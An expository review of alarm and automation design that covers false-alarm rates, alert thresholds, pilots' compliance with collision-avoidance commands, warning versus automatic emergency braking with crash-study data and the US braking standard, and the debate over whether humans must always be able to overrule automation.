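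Other researchers have found much higher proportions of unhelpful alerts. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts were a nuisance at centres that handle aircraft en route, compared with 44% at facilities that handle aircraft near airports. They also estimated that 91% of en-route warnings that an aircraft was too low were a nuisance. These estimates are based partly on how often and when controllers responded, so they are not independent evidence of whether nuisance alerts make controllers respond less.

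The most extreme figures come from upper airspace in West Africa. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) covers 315 short-term conflict alerts over 11 months, of which experts judged 313 false. The predictive value was 0.6%, even lower than in the first braking example, although the alarm is meant to be one of the last barriers against a collision.

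### Choosing a threshold for the detector and the human together

If a detector acts by itself, a designer can find the best threshold from the costs of its errors. The detector should act whenever the expected harm from staying silent exceeds the expected harm from acting. If p is the probability of a hazard, this means acting when

p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

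If a miss does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, the detector should act whenever the probability of a real problem is above about 5%, even though it will then raise false alarms fairly often.

In *Systems with Human Monitors*, Sorkin and Woods (1985) modelled a detector that alerts a person, who then decides what to do. They treated the person as a second detector, with noisy information that partly overlaps with the machine's. Designers usually chose the threshold that gave the machine the best balance of hits and false alarms, but in the model this threshold did not give the best results for machine and person together. Their joint performance depended heavily on how the threshold interacted with the person's way of monitoring. Sorkin and Woods concluded that designers could make large gains by taking the operator's workload into account when setting the threshold.

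A simpler calculation with invented figures illustrates why. Suppose a factory's gas detector has a d′ of 3.5. Over several years it encounters 100 leaks and 2,000 harmless disturbances, such as fumes from cleaning products. A missed leak does 20 units of harm and an unnecessary response does one. Staff respond to 60% of alerts when just over half are right, and to 95% when most are right.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
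|---|---|---|
| Leaks detected | 96 | 85 |
| False alarms | 80 | 14 |
| Predictive value | 55% | 86% |
| Harm if the detector closes the valve itself | 160 | 314 |
| Leaks that staff respond to | 58 | 81 |
| Harm if staff have to respond | about 900 | about 400 |

The lower threshold is best for a detector that closes the valve itself. If staff have to respond, the higher threshold is better, even though it misses 11 more leaks, because staff ignore far fewer of the alerts they get. This result depends on how much false alarms discourage staff from responding. If staff responded to 95% of alerts with either threshold, the lower one would be better.

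A designer also has to consider whether the operator's information differs from the detector's. An operator who checks the same sensor reading that triggered the alert will tend to make the same mistake as the detector. A school caretaker who goes to the boiler room to smell for gas is a better check than one who rereads the meter. In an experiment that varied this overlap, the operator and the alarm together became less accurate as their information became more alike, and sometimes the alarm's benefits did not outweigh its drawbacks.

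### Alarms with more than two stages

An ordinary alarm is either silent or sounding. A likelihood alarm has additional states that indicate how probable the hazard is. A car, for example, might show an amber light for a possible emergency and a red light for a probable one. Designers hope that people will respond reliably to the red light and save their attention by being more skeptical of the amber one.

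Wickens and Colcombe tested a three-stage version in both of their experiments and found no overall benefit. Pilots flew slightly worse with it in the first experiment, and in the second they identified conflicts less accurately when the joystick task was hard. The middle stage covered aircraft that would pass at three or four miles, just on either side of the limit for a conflict, so some researchers consider it a measure of distance rather than likelihood.

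A laboratory simulation of a chemical plant produced better results. Sixty participants calculated how much of each chemical to order while an alarm system checked a container of the finished product every eight seconds. With the two-stage system, all 68 alerts in a session looked the same. The three-stage system divided them into 16 red alarms, 14 of which were correct, and 52 amber warnings, which were correct much less often.

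Participants who had no way to check an alert responded to about two-thirds of the alerts from a two-stage alert system. With three stages, they responded to 99% of the red alarms and 31% of the amber warnings, and made fewer wrong decisions. The cry-wolf effect persisted, but it mostly affected the alerts least likely to be right.

Other participants could click a button to see an image of the container, which showed whether the alert was right. They made far fewer mistakes than those who could not check. The third stage did not reduce their mistakes further, but it did save them work. With the two-stage alarm they checked 92% of alerts, but with the three-stage alarm they acted on most red alarms without checking. Whether or not participants could check, those with the three-stage alarm completed more orders.

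A later experiment with the same simulated plant compared four alarms in a group of 60 students who could not check the alerts. All four alarms had the same sensitivity, and 30% of containers were faulty.

| Alarm | Predictive value of each kind of alert |
|---|---|
| Two stages, low threshold | 43% |
| Two stages, higher threshold | 69% |
| Three stages | 29% and 88% |
| Four stages | 18%, 50% and 88% |

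The students did best with the two-stage alarm that had the higher threshold. That alarm missed more faulty containers than the others, but the students who used it missed the fewest because they responded every time it sounded. Sorkin and Woods had predicted this kind of result.

The additional stages helped less. The students were significantly better at telling faulty containers from good ones with four stages than with the low-threshold two-stage alarm. With three stages they were not, and the difference between three and four stages was not significant either. None of the alarms changed how many orders the students completed. Most of the students with four stages ignored the lowest one, and half responded to nearly all alerts in the middle one. In effect, they used the four-stage alarm as a two-stage alarm with a higher threshold.

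The better alarm had a predictive value of about 70% both in this experiment and in Wickens and Colcombe's, although their pilots did better with the lower of two thresholds. At the low threshold, most alerts were still correct in the cockpit experiment, while most were false in the chemical plant. Two laboratory tasks are not enough to make 70% a target, particularly since hazards in both were far more common than in most workplaces. For a hazard as rare as the one on the motorway, a threshold high enough to reach 70% would cause many misses unless the detector was extremely sensitive.

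Manufacturers may also be reluctant to set high thresholds, because they may expect to be held responsible for a hazard that their detector missed but not for one that an operator ignored after too many false alarms. A four-stage alarm may be an acceptable compromise, because it still gives some indication of the less likely hazards.

### Pilots who do not follow a correct alert

People also don't always follow alerts that are right. In a 1993 survey about TCAS, the collision avoidance system that gives pilots instructions to climb or descend, pilots reported intentionally not following them in about a quarter of cases. Sometimes they had good reason, such as when they could see the other aircraft and knew from the radio where it was going.

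*Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands During Closely Spaced Parallel Approaches* (Pritchett and Hansman, 1997) studied a situation with much less room for judgement. Eighteen airline pilots, who averaged 15,200 flying hours, flew simulated landings in cloud while another aircraft approached a parallel runway 4,300 feet away. On every approach, the other aircraft strayed towards them. A system based on TCAS gave a command in two-thirds of the approaches, and in the rest the pilots had only a traffic display.

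The pilots did not follow the command in about 40% of the approaches where they received one. About two-thirds of their responses began within the five seconds that TCAS allows, but only 61% of those matched the command, so slow reactions do not explain the problem. The pilots often turned, although TCAS commands only climbs and descents, and those who turned were less likely to follow the vertical command.

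Near misses, in which the aircraft came within 500 feet of each other, were least common when pilots received a command and followed it, and most common when they received none and chose a different manoeuvre. Even pilots who did not follow the command exactly kept a distance of 1,000 feet more often than those who received no command, so the alert was useful to them as a prompt.

Pritchett and Hansman had designed displays that showed the path the other aircraft was supposed to follow. The pilots strongly preferred these displays, but they followed the commands less often and had more near misses when using them. The displays drew attention to how far the other aircraft had moved sideways from its path, while TCAS also uses how fast the two aircraft are converging. Pritchett and Hansman suspect that the pilots were using the displays to make their own assessment, which sometimes conflicted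 with the command.

They tested this idea in a later experiment by showing people the rule behind the alert. The 12 participants included three flight instructors and three students who had never flown, but no airline crew. They watched for an aircraft straying from a parallel approach 2,000 feet away, and decided when an avoidance manoeuvre was needed.

The experiment used two alert rules. The simple rule gave an alert when the other aircraft entered a fixed zone between the two approach paths. People had judged the danger in a similar way in an earlier experiment without alerts. The more advanced rule estimated the risk of collision from the other aircraft's position, speed, heading and bank. It gave earlier alerts when the aircraft was converging fast, and fewer false alarms. The display showed the boundary for one of the rules or for neither, so the display could agree or disagree with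 the alert.

When participants received alerts from the simple rule, they reacted closer to the moment of the alert if the display showed either boundary, even the one that did not match the rule. With the advanced rule, they reacted closest to the alert when the display showed the matching boundary and furthest from it when the display showed the simple rule's boundary. Those differences fit the theory, but they varied too much between participants to be statistically significant.

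Matching the display to the alert therefore looks promising, but participants still reacted too late or missed the danger fairly often with every display. The boundary for the advanced rule also changed size and shape every second, which Pritchett and Hansman thought might distract a pilot during landing.

One explanation for why pilots check commands is that the alerts have low predictive value. Pilots rarely see an alert that prevents a collision, but they do see false ones. By one estimate, TCAS gave false alarms on 10% of normal approaches to runways 1,800 feet apart. Pilots who have learned to expect false alarms have a reason to check each alert, and checking takes time even when they then follow the command.

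A designer who assumes full compliance will overestimate what an alert achieves. If a system gives a command in 95% of dangerous encounters and pilots follow 60% of its commands, pilots make the planned response in only 57% of dangerous encounters. Some of the other 43% will still end safely because the pilots do something else that works.

### Collecting the figures for a particular alert

All of these quantities are hard to measure when hazards are rare. To show with 95% confidence that a car's false-alarm rate is below one in 100,000, a manufacturer would need about 300,000 safe encounters without a single false alarm. Real emergencies are too infrequent for measuring the hit rate, so the manufacturer has to stage them. The car would have to detect 59 staged emergencies in a row to show, with the same confidence, that its hit rate is at least 95%. Staged emergencies also tend to leave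 out complications found in real ones, such as rain on the radar and unusual vehicles.

The predictive value is the easiest figure to get for an alert already in service, because staff can review a sample of past alerts. An alert wasn't necessarily false just because nothing bad happened. If the driver brakes at the chime and avoids a collision, the outcome looks the same as after a false alarm. Reviewers have to work out what would have happened without the response, as Wickens and colleagues tried to do with the aircraft tracks. They also need to sample periods without alerts, because a log of alerts doesn't include misses.

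Response times for true and false alerts also need separate analysis, because an average over both combines prompt responses to real hazards with slow responses to alerts that operators correctly recognised as false. In the air traffic study, the centres with more false alerts had more unanswered alerts. This would have looked like a cry-wolf effect if the researchers had not examined the true alerts separately.

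## Choosing between a warning and an automatic action

After estimating how often an alert will be right and how people will respond to it, a designer decides whether the machine should warn someone or act by itself. Either choice will sometimes fail, so the designer has to compare how often each would fail and how much harm would result.

### The expected-value test

*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) uses expected-value decision theory to derive a simple criterion for deciding whether a person or a machine should handle a failure. For each option, you multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results, then choose the option with the higher total.

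The test needs a value for each of the four possible outcomes: a hit, a miss, a false alarm, and correctly doing nothing. It also needs the hit rate H and false-alarm rate F of both parties, and the prior probability of failure, which is another name for the base rate b. The expected value of giving the job to either party is then

b[H × V(hit) + (1 − H) × V(miss)] + (1 − b)[F × V(false alarm) + (1 − F) × V(doing nothing)]

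Write Hₘ and Fₘ for the machine's rates, and Hₚ and Fₚ for the person's. Subtracting the person's total from the machine's gives the condition for choosing the machine:

b(Hₘ − Hₚ)[V(hit) − V(miss)] > (1 − b)(Fₘ − Fₚ)[V(doing nothing) − V(false alarm)]

The left side is the gain from failures that the machine would catch and the person would miss, and the right side is the loss from the machine's additional false alarms. If the machine catches more failures and raises fewer false alarms, it is the better choice whatever the outcomes are worth.

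Usually the machine is better than the operator at either catching failures or avoiding needless shutdowns, and worse at the other. Suppose a cooling pump has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on any given day. An operator watching the gauges notices 80% of failures and shuts the pump down needlessly on 0.1% of days without a failure. An automatic cut-out would catch 99% of failures but cause needless shutdowns on 1% of days without one. Catching a failure saves £200,000 compared with missing it, and a needless shutdown costs £5,000.

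The cut-out's better detection is worth £38 a day (0.001 × 0.19 × £200,000), but its extra false alarms cost £45 a day (0.999 × 0.009 × £5,000), so the operator should keep the job. If the pump failed on one day in 500 instead, the gain would double to £76 a day and the cut-out would be the better choice. The decision depends on the failure rate, which an engineer could easily misjudge by a factor of two when the pump is new.

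The person's hit and false-alarm rates are also hard to obtain, because they change with fatigue, workload and how often failures happen. An operator who sees a staged failure every hour in a simulator will probably notice more of them than one who has waited three years for the first. The values are difficult because they have to be in the same unit, even if a miss injures a passenger and a false alarm wastes an airline's fuel and time.

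Sheridan and Parasuraman treat the values as the same whether a person or a machine does the job. This is reasonable for a pump, which stops in the same way whoever switches it off, but not when the machine responds more drastically than a person would, because the machine's false alarms then do more harm than a person's.

Their paper also discusses criteria other than expected value. If a single disaster would bankrupt a company, the company might reasonably choose the option with the fewest misses, even if that option costs more on average.

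### The driver who fails to brake

Sheridan and Parasuraman suggest using the same method to compare different kinds of automation, such as a car that warns its driver and a car that brakes by itself. Inagaki and Sheridan work out the probabilities for this case. In their model, the car intervenes only if its software classifies the road situation as unsafe and detects that the driver isn't braking. It then either sounds a warning ("support by warning") or applies the brakes ("support by action").

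If the situation really is unsafe and the driver really isn't braking, the probabilities of preventing an accident are

warning: P(unsafe detected) × P(inaction detected) × P(driver responds)

braking: P(unsafe detected) × P(inaction detected)

The only difference is the last factor, which can't be more than 1, so automatic braking always prevents at least as many accidents as a warning from the same detector.

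The motorway car detects 95% of dangerous encounters. Suppose it recognises 99% of the time that a driver isn't braking, and that 70% of drivers respond to its warning in time. A warning then prevents about 66% of the accidents (0.95 × 0.99 × 0.7), and automatic braking prevents about 94% (0.95 × 0.99). The 70% is an invented average over all drivers who have failed to brake, many of whom are watching the road but have misjudged the situation. For a driver who has turned to the back seat, the figure is close to zero.

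False interventions are equally likely with both designs. If the road is safe and the driver isn't braking, either design intervenes when the software misclassifies the situation as dangerous and correctly detects that she isn't braking. The table applies this over 10 million encounters to the two detectors from the last section, which differed only in their false-alarm rates.

| | Warning | Automatic braking |
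|---|---|---|
| Dangerous encounters | 100 | 100 |
| Accidents prevented | about 66 | about 94 |
| False interventions at a false-alarm rate of 0.001 | about 9,900 | about 9,900 |
| False interventions at a false-alarm rate of 0.00001 | about 99 | about 99 |

Inagaki also worked with Itoh and Nagai to compare the two designs in a driving simulator. Warnings prevented fewer accidents when drivers ignored them, and drivers accepted the automatic braking well. But the simulated software never made a mistake, so the experiments couldn't show how drivers would feel about a car that stopped for no reason.

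### How much a false stop may cost

Automatic braking prevents 28 more crashes than a warning does, but it turns every false warning into a false stop. Whether braking is better depends on how bad a false stop is compared with a crash.

Let C be the cost of a crash, and c the additional cost of a false stop over a false warning. Let R be the probability that the driver responds to a warning, and D the probability that the software detects her inaction. For each encounter, the expected gain from braking instead of warning is bHD(1 − R)C, and the expected loss is (1 − b)FDc. D appears in both and cancels, so braking is worth it if

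c / C < (1 − R) × Hb / (F(1 − b))

The last fraction is the number of correct alerts for every false one. To find the limit, a designer multiplies that ratio by the share of people who won't respond to a warning in time.

The detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.001 gives 95 correct alerts for about 10,000 false ones, a ratio of 0.0095. If 30% of drivers don't respond to warnings, automatic stopping is justified only if the extra cost of a false stop over a false warning is at most 0.285% of the cost of a crash. The detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.00001 gives 95 correct alerts for about 100 false ones, which raises the limit to 28.5%. If an average crash costs £100,000, the limits are £285 and £28,500.

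Most false stops probably only frighten the driver, but in a few of them the car behind will hit hers. If we ignore the frights and assume that such a collision does as much harm as the crash the brakes are meant to prevent, automatic braking with the first detector does more harm than good when more than about one false stop in 350 ends in a collision. With the second detector, the threshold is about one in 3.5.

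The limit also depends on how many drivers respond to the warning. If 95% responded, the first detector's limit would fall to about 0.05%, because braking would prevent few additional crashes. If nobody responded, the limit would rise to 0.95%.

The same formula works for other alerts. Suppose the hospital's data-theft detector gives one correct alert for every nine false ones, and the night staff would respond too late to half of the real thefts. Disconnecting the server automatically is worth it if the extra harm from a false disconnection, compared with a false message, is at most 5.6% of the harm from a theft (0.5 × 1/9). That seems unlikely for the server that holds the prescriptions, but quite possible for one that holds old newsletters. The hospital could let the same detector disconnect some servers automatically and only alert staff about others.

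### What the equations leave out

Inagaki and Sheridan assume that errors about the road and errors about the driver are statistically independent. This is reasonable if the car observes the road by radar and the driver through the brake pedal, but less so if it uses cameras for both, since darkness could affect both cameras at once. The driver's response may also fail in the same conditions as the detector. Heavy rain, for example, makes a stopped car harder for both to detect.

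Such overlaps have little effect on the results as long as the three probabilities are right on average over all dangerous encounters. However the failures overlap, the warning then prevents between 64% and 70% of the accidents, and braking prevents between 94% and 95%. Errors in these averages are a bigger problem. A manufacturer that measured the probabilities on a dry test track in daylight would probably overestimate all three.

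The equations also use a fixed response rate for drivers, although people respond less to alerts that are usually false. Fewer than 1% of the first detector's alerts are correct, so a 70% response rate is almost certainly too high for it, and a warning would prevent fewer accidents than calculated. If drivers braked hard at nearly every chime, they would also brake hard at the false ones, and a false warning would be almost as harmful as a false stop. A warning therefore keeps its advantage over automatic braking only if drivers can check whether it is correct, so that they brake for the car and ignore the chime for the metal sign.

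Checking takes time, which the equations don't include. They give both designs the same detection and false-alarm rates. On the motorway, however, automatic brakes can wait almost 1.5 seconds, three times as long as the software takes to sound its chime, so they can act on more data and should make fewer errors.

A car can take advantage of this by warning first and braking later. *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour* (Inagaki, 2011) describes a pre-crash system that tightens the seat belt and warns the driver, then brakes if she is late to respond. Suppose the early warning has a false-alarm rate of 0.001, and the car waits for more data before braking, which lowers the rate to 0.00001. Over 10 million encounters, the driver gets about 9,900 false warnings but only about 99 false stops. The car still prevents at least 94 of the 100 accidents, provided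 it has enough room to stop when it brakes later.

That condition matters because the model has no term for brakes that work but come on too late to prevent a collision. It would count a collision at half the original speed as a failure, although the impact has only about a quarter of the energy of one at the original speed.

In Japan, manufacturers at first built automatic braking to reduce the damage from a collision, not to prevent one. Inagaki explains that the authorities worried drivers might stop paying attention to the traffic if a car performed every safety action by itself. He doubts that this would happen with emergency braking. Drivers rarely see the system work, so they have little basis for trusting it. It operates for only a few seconds, so they can't use the time it saves for anything else, as they can with adaptive cruise control. And if it went wrong, they would have no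 time to step in. He concludes that people wouldn't risk their lives for so little benefit.

This argument is about deliberate reliance, and it is weaker for a driver who gradually gets used to looking at her phone without ever deciding to leave the braking to the car. Crash records are better evidence on this point because they include the effects of any change in how people drive.

### Crashes with and without automatic braking

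By 2018, researchers considered both warnings and automatic braking effective. In *Real-world effects of General Motors Forward Collision Alert and Front Automatic Braking*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Cicchino (2018) took this as established and tested whether General Motors' versions worked. The Institute's studies were small compared with those of the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers and the US Department of Transportation pool their data.

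*Real-World Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2020 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Aukema, Berman and colleagues) reports a PARTS study that compared warnings alone with warnings plus automatic braking. The researchers matched equipment records for 47 million vehicles with police reports from 13 states and identified 2.4 million vehicles that had been in crashes.

They had no reliable record of how far each vehicle had travelled, so they used a method called quasi-induced exposure. They compared the number of vehicles that ran into the one in front with the number that were hit from behind. The second number stands in for time spent in traffic, because a car's own forward-looking system should have little effect on whether it is hit from behind. If cars with a system are hit as often as other cars but hit others half as often, the system has apparently halved those crashes. The researchers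 also adjusted for factors such as the driver's age and the weather.

| Reduction in front-to-rear crashes (95% confidence interval) | Warning alone | Warning and automatic braking |
|---|---|---|
| All crashes | 16% (13–20%) | 49% (48–50%) |
| Crashes with injuries | 19% (13–25%) | 53% (51–54%) |

The two figures are in the order the model predicts, but both are much lower than the 66% and 94% in the example. This is partly because the model covers only drivers who haven't braked, while the crash figures include drivers who braked too late or not hard enough. Real systems also operated in worse conditions than the example assumes.

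The ratio between the two figures is more informative. In the model, dividing the effect of the warning by the effect of braking gives the probability that the driver responds. On the road, 16% divided by 49% is about a third, less than half of the 70% in the example. If drivers responded to only a third of warnings, the limits on the harm of a false stop would more than double, to about 0.64% and 64% of the harm of a crash.

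This is a rough estimate, because nobody assigned the two systems to cars at random. Cars with only a warning may have had older sensors or different kinds of drivers, and some of those drivers may have switched the warning off.

PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) extended the work to 98 million vehicles and 16 states. It again found a 49% reduction with automatic braking, and the reduction rose from 46% for the 2015–2017 models to 52% for the 2021–2023 models. It doesn't repeat the comparison with warnings alone because too few newer models have only a warning, so the earlier study is still the better guide for choosing between the two.

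In the 2025 study, 115,248 vehicles with automatic braking had hit the vehicle in front and 364,432 had been hit from behind, a ratio of 0.32. For vehicles without it, the numbers were 467,649 and 618,350, a ratio of 0.76. The ratio was 58% lower for vehicles with automatic braking. Adjustments, including one for newer vehicles having fewer crashes in general, brought that reduction down to 49%.

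The method miscounts crashes caused by false stops. When a car brakes for no reason and the car behind hits it, the crash goes into the comparison group, which makes the system look better instead of worse. The error is probably small. If automatic braking made cars 5% more likely to be hit from behind, the true reduction would be about 46% instead of 49%. But these studies can't show whether automatic braking has that effect, so they measure the benefit in the break-even calculation but not the harm from false stops.

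PARTS also found that automatic braking worked less well in the dark, in bad weather, on wet roads and on curves, which can make driving harder for people too. It also worked less well when the vehicle ahead was a motorcycle, bus or lorry. Automatic braking reduced injury crashes involving pedestrians and other people outside vehicles by only 9% (confidence interval 3% to 14%). If that is mainly because the systems fail to detect people, giving the systems more authority won't help much.

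The advantage of automatic action over a warning is less clear for cars that drift off the road. A lane departure warning alone reduced these crashes by 2%, which was not statistically significant. Adding a system that steers the car back towards its lane brought the reduction to 5%, but the two confidence intervals overlap.

More recent studies have measured injury crashes. PARTS's *Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury* reports nearly 60% fewer rear-end injury crashes for 2021–2023 models with automatic braking. CollisionWeek's *GM-UMTRI Study Finds Advanced Driver Assistance Features Cut Injury Crashes* (2026) gives a similar figure, 57%, from a study of General Motors vehicles from model years 2020 to 2024. General Motors carried out that study with the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute, a long-time collaborator (UMTRI, 2026). The company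 has an obvious interest in the result, but the finding is more believable because it agrees with the PARTS figure, which draws on data from several manufacturers.

### False stops and the American standard

There is much less evidence about false stops. According to Land Line's *NHTSA*, an article for lorry drivers, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation in May 2023 into certain Freightliner lorries after 18 complaints that they had braked with nothing in the way. Some stopped completely in a traffic lane. The investigation was still open when the article appeared. Lorry drivers have also told regulators that overpass shadows and guardrails on curves have set off false braking.

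Converting eighteen complaints into a false-alarm rate requires knowing how far the lorries had driven and how many drivers never complained. The figure also doesn't transfer directly to cars, because an 80,000-pound lorry takes longer to stop than a car and its load can shift.

In May 2024, NHTSA issued FMVSS No. 127, a standard that requires both a warning and automatic braking in new cars and light trucks. The amended text, published in the Federal Register as *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), clarified what the warning must look and sound like, but NHTSA denied most of the other changes that manufacturers had requested. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) summarises the main requirements. A car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 miles per hour. It must also brake automatically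 at up to 90 miles per hour if a collision with a vehicle is imminent, and at up to 45 if it detects a pedestrian. It must detect pedestrians in both daylight and darkness.

This is far more demanding than what manufacturers had already agreed to. In 2016, 20 of them pledged to fit automatic braking to nearly all their light vehicles. ClubAlfa's *Stellantis crosses the finish line as heavy-duty trucks finally get standard AEB* reports that the last of them met the pledge in 2026. To qualify, a system had to slow the car by at least 10 miles per hour in a test at either 12 or 25 miles per hour, or by at least 5 miles per hour in both tests. Most current systems do much better.

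At the higher speed, the software has to decide earlier, which makes the decision harder. A car that slows by 8 metres per second every second needs about 8 metres to stop from 25 miles per hour, so it can wait to brake until 0.7 seconds before it would hit a stationary vehicle. From 62 miles per hour it needs about 48 metres and has to start braking 1.7 seconds before impact. At that point the software has less radar data, and a driver who has seen the obstacle may be about to steer around it. A requirement to avoid every collision at high speed can therefore lead a manufacturer to allow more false stops.

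Carmakers make a similar objection. Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters report, quotes the head of their trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, as warning that the standard would make cars brake unpredictably and confuse their drivers. The association sued in January 2025 to block the standard, which it considers practically impossible to meet with available technology. NHTSA had estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year, at an annual cost of $354 million. Both sides have a stake, since the association's members would have to pay for the systems and NHTSA was defending its own rule.

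NHTSA has since accepted part of the carmakers' case. On 24 November 2026, it proposed moving the deadline for large manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that the agency's preliminary tests of 2025 models found problems at high speeds and in low light. Safety advocates called the delay unnecessary. The 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA adopts the change, although some reports described the extension as final.

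The agency is also asking for comments on the technical requirements. SlashGear's *NHTSA Proposes A New Deadline For Mandatory Automatic Emergency Brakes* suggests that the agency might reconsider the mandate if someone can show that unexpected braking is a significant safety risk. To show that, a manufacturer would have to report how many false stops its cars make for each crash they prevent, and how many of those stops end in a rear-end collision.

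## Deciding whether a human must always have the last word

The expected-value test can favour a machine that acts without anyone's consent. Many engineers, pilots and lawmakers object to such machines on the principle of full subordination, under which automation may advise and assist but a human must always be able to overrule it.

### The argument for full subordination

The principle belongs to human-centred automation, an approach to design set out by Woods (1989) and by Billings in his book *Aviation Automation* (1997). Both wanted the human to remain the final authority over the automation. Their case can be put as three premises and a conclusion:

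1. People answer for the safety of the system.
2. Whoever answers for safety must be able to overrule the machine.
3. Designers cannot foresee every situation, so the machine will sometimes be wrong in ways that only a person on the spot can correct.
4. Automation must therefore always yield to the human.

The first two premises are about fairness. Inagaki (2008) explains in *Smart Collaboration Between Humans and Machines Based on Mutual Understanding* that human-centred automation puts the human in command because the human bears the ultimate responsibility for safety. It would be unfair to hold a pilot responsible for a crash if the aircraft had stopped her from preventing it.

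The third premise is that events will occur over the life of an aircraft or a power station that nobody thought of during the design, and operators will then have to complete the designers' work. Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines*, calls this the most obvious reason why so many systems still have operators.

IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, still defends the principle. In its position paper on automated systems that influence an aircraft's flight path, speed or energy, it says pilots should be continuously aware of these systems, be able to override or disengage them instantly, and keep ultimate authority over the aircraft.

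The Convention on Road Traffic, a 1968 United Nations treaty, similarly states in Article 13.1 that every driver "shall in all circumstances have his vehicle under control". Japan's Advanced Safety Vehicle project, which the government and carmakers began in 1991, is also based on the assumption that the driver is responsible. Its guidelines require assistance systems to act in line with the driver's intent and to let the driver override them. Inagaki points out that a car that brakes because its driver is late to do so already goes beyond human-centred automation, since the car decides to brake.

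### What an alert is for if it may only advise

Inagaki and Sheridan ask whether a machine that detects a driver's failure to act should do nothing just because nobody has told it to intervene. They also ask whether it should let a driver do something apparently dangerous on the assumption that she must have a good reason.

These questions lead to the main objection to full subordination. An alert that may only advise depends on a person to act on it, but people most need help when they are late, mistaken or incapacitated. A driver who has turned to the back seat hears the chime too late to stop. A driver who is sure that the next lane is empty may take a warning for a false alarm. No advice will help a driver who has fainted. But a driver who is attentive and right hardly needs the alert, so it is unclear what the automation is for.

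A collision over southern Germany in 2002 shows the harm that can result when a human has the last word and is wrong. Both aircraft carried TCAS, which coordinates its instructions so that one aircraft climbs while the other descends. One crew descended as instructed, but the other also descended, although their system had told them to climb. Inagaki uses the case to show how risky it is to do the opposite of a coordinated instruction. The crew that disregarded TCAS cancelled out the other crew's manoeuvre, so their decision also determined the outcome for people who had no part in making it.

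Some combat aircraft have an automatic ground collision avoidance system that can take control from the pilot. When it predicts that the aircraft will hit the ground, it warns the pilot to pull up. If the pilot pulls up hard, the system doesn't intervene, but if there is no response, it takes control and pulls up by itself. Its role is clear because it acts only when the pilot has not.

Always giving the human the last word is hardest to defend when that person is incapacitated. But to take over in that case, the machine has to recognise the incapacity, and Saito, Itoh and Inagaki, in *Bringing a Vehicle to a Controlled Stop*, say that existing systems for detecting drowsiness tend to be unreliable. Automatic braking largely avoids this problem because it only has to establish that the driver isn't braking, whatever the reason.

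### Testing the premises

People are responsible for safety, but the person at the controls need not be responsible for all of it. A manufacturer could be responsible for the one second in which only the brakes can prevent a collision, and the driver for the rest of the journey. Premise 1 would still be true, but it would not justify giving the driver a veto during that second. How the law divides responsibility is a separate question.

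Premise 2 is reasonable if the person can use the power to overrule the automation. On a test flight at Toulouse in 1994, the pilots of an Airbus A330 had that power and still lost control. They engaged the autopilot six seconds after take-off, and two seconds later they reduced one engine to idle to simulate a failure. The autopilot had calculated a climb of 6,000 feet per minute for two working engines, but with one engine the aircraft could manage only 2,000. The autopilot kept raising the nose to maintain the calculated climb. The pilots realised something was wrong but couldn't work out what the autopilot was doing or why. By the time the captain disconnected it, the nose was more than 31 degrees up, and he could not recover.

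The captain had the last word throughout, but this did not save the aircraft. The instant disengagement that IFALPA demands would not have been enough either, because the delay was in understanding the problem. Its other demand, that pilots remain aware of what the automation is doing, comes closer to addressing the cause.

A person can also exercise authority in advance. Inagaki argues that automation may take a life-saving action without waiting for an order if the operator has approved such actions beforehand. His example is the crash near Cali, where the pilots applied full thrust but left the speed brakes out. A pilot could agree before any flight that the aircraft should retract the brakes in that situation. Such consent is meaningful only if people know what they are agreeing to. Airline pilots learn about such a mechanism in training, but many drivers never read their car's manual.

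Premise 3 is true, and it is the best reason for keeping people in command of open-ended tasks. A control room operator may know that a contractor is welding near a smoke detector, which no designer could have programmed into the alarm. But some situations, such as full thrust with the speed brakes extended, are narrow enough to define in advance, so the possibility of surprises is a weak argument against retracting the brakes automatically. People can also fail to handle unforeseen events, as happened at Toulouse.

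Even if all three premises are true, they show only that the machine will sometimes be wrong and that people need some way to correct it. Concluding that it must always yield to a human also requires assuming that people would overrule it mostly when it is wrong, or that overruling a correct action does little harm.

Whether an operator's veto does more good than harm depends partly on how often the machine is right. Suppose a machine is right in 90 of every 100 actions, and its operator cancels half of the wrong ones but also a fifth of the right ones. She prevents 5 wrong actions and blocks 18 right ones, so her veto does more good than harm only if a wrong action is more than 3.6 times as harmful as a blocked right one. If the machine were right only half the time and she cancelled the same shares, she would prevent 25 wrong actions and block 10 right ones. Her veto would then be worth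 having even if a wrong action did only half as much harm as a blocked right one.

### What an adviser can still do

The objection to full subordination also goes too far. Many people who have failed to act are inattentive but can still respond if an alert directs them to the hazard in time. In the braking example, 70% of the drivers who had not braked responded to a warning, so an alert with no power to act could still help most of them, though not the other 30%.

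Advice can also add evidence, sometimes a great deal. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one of them has examined the patient and flags the disease, the chance that the patient has it is 6.5%. If both flag it using independent evidence, the chance rises to 83%, which might justify a risky treatment that a single flag could not.

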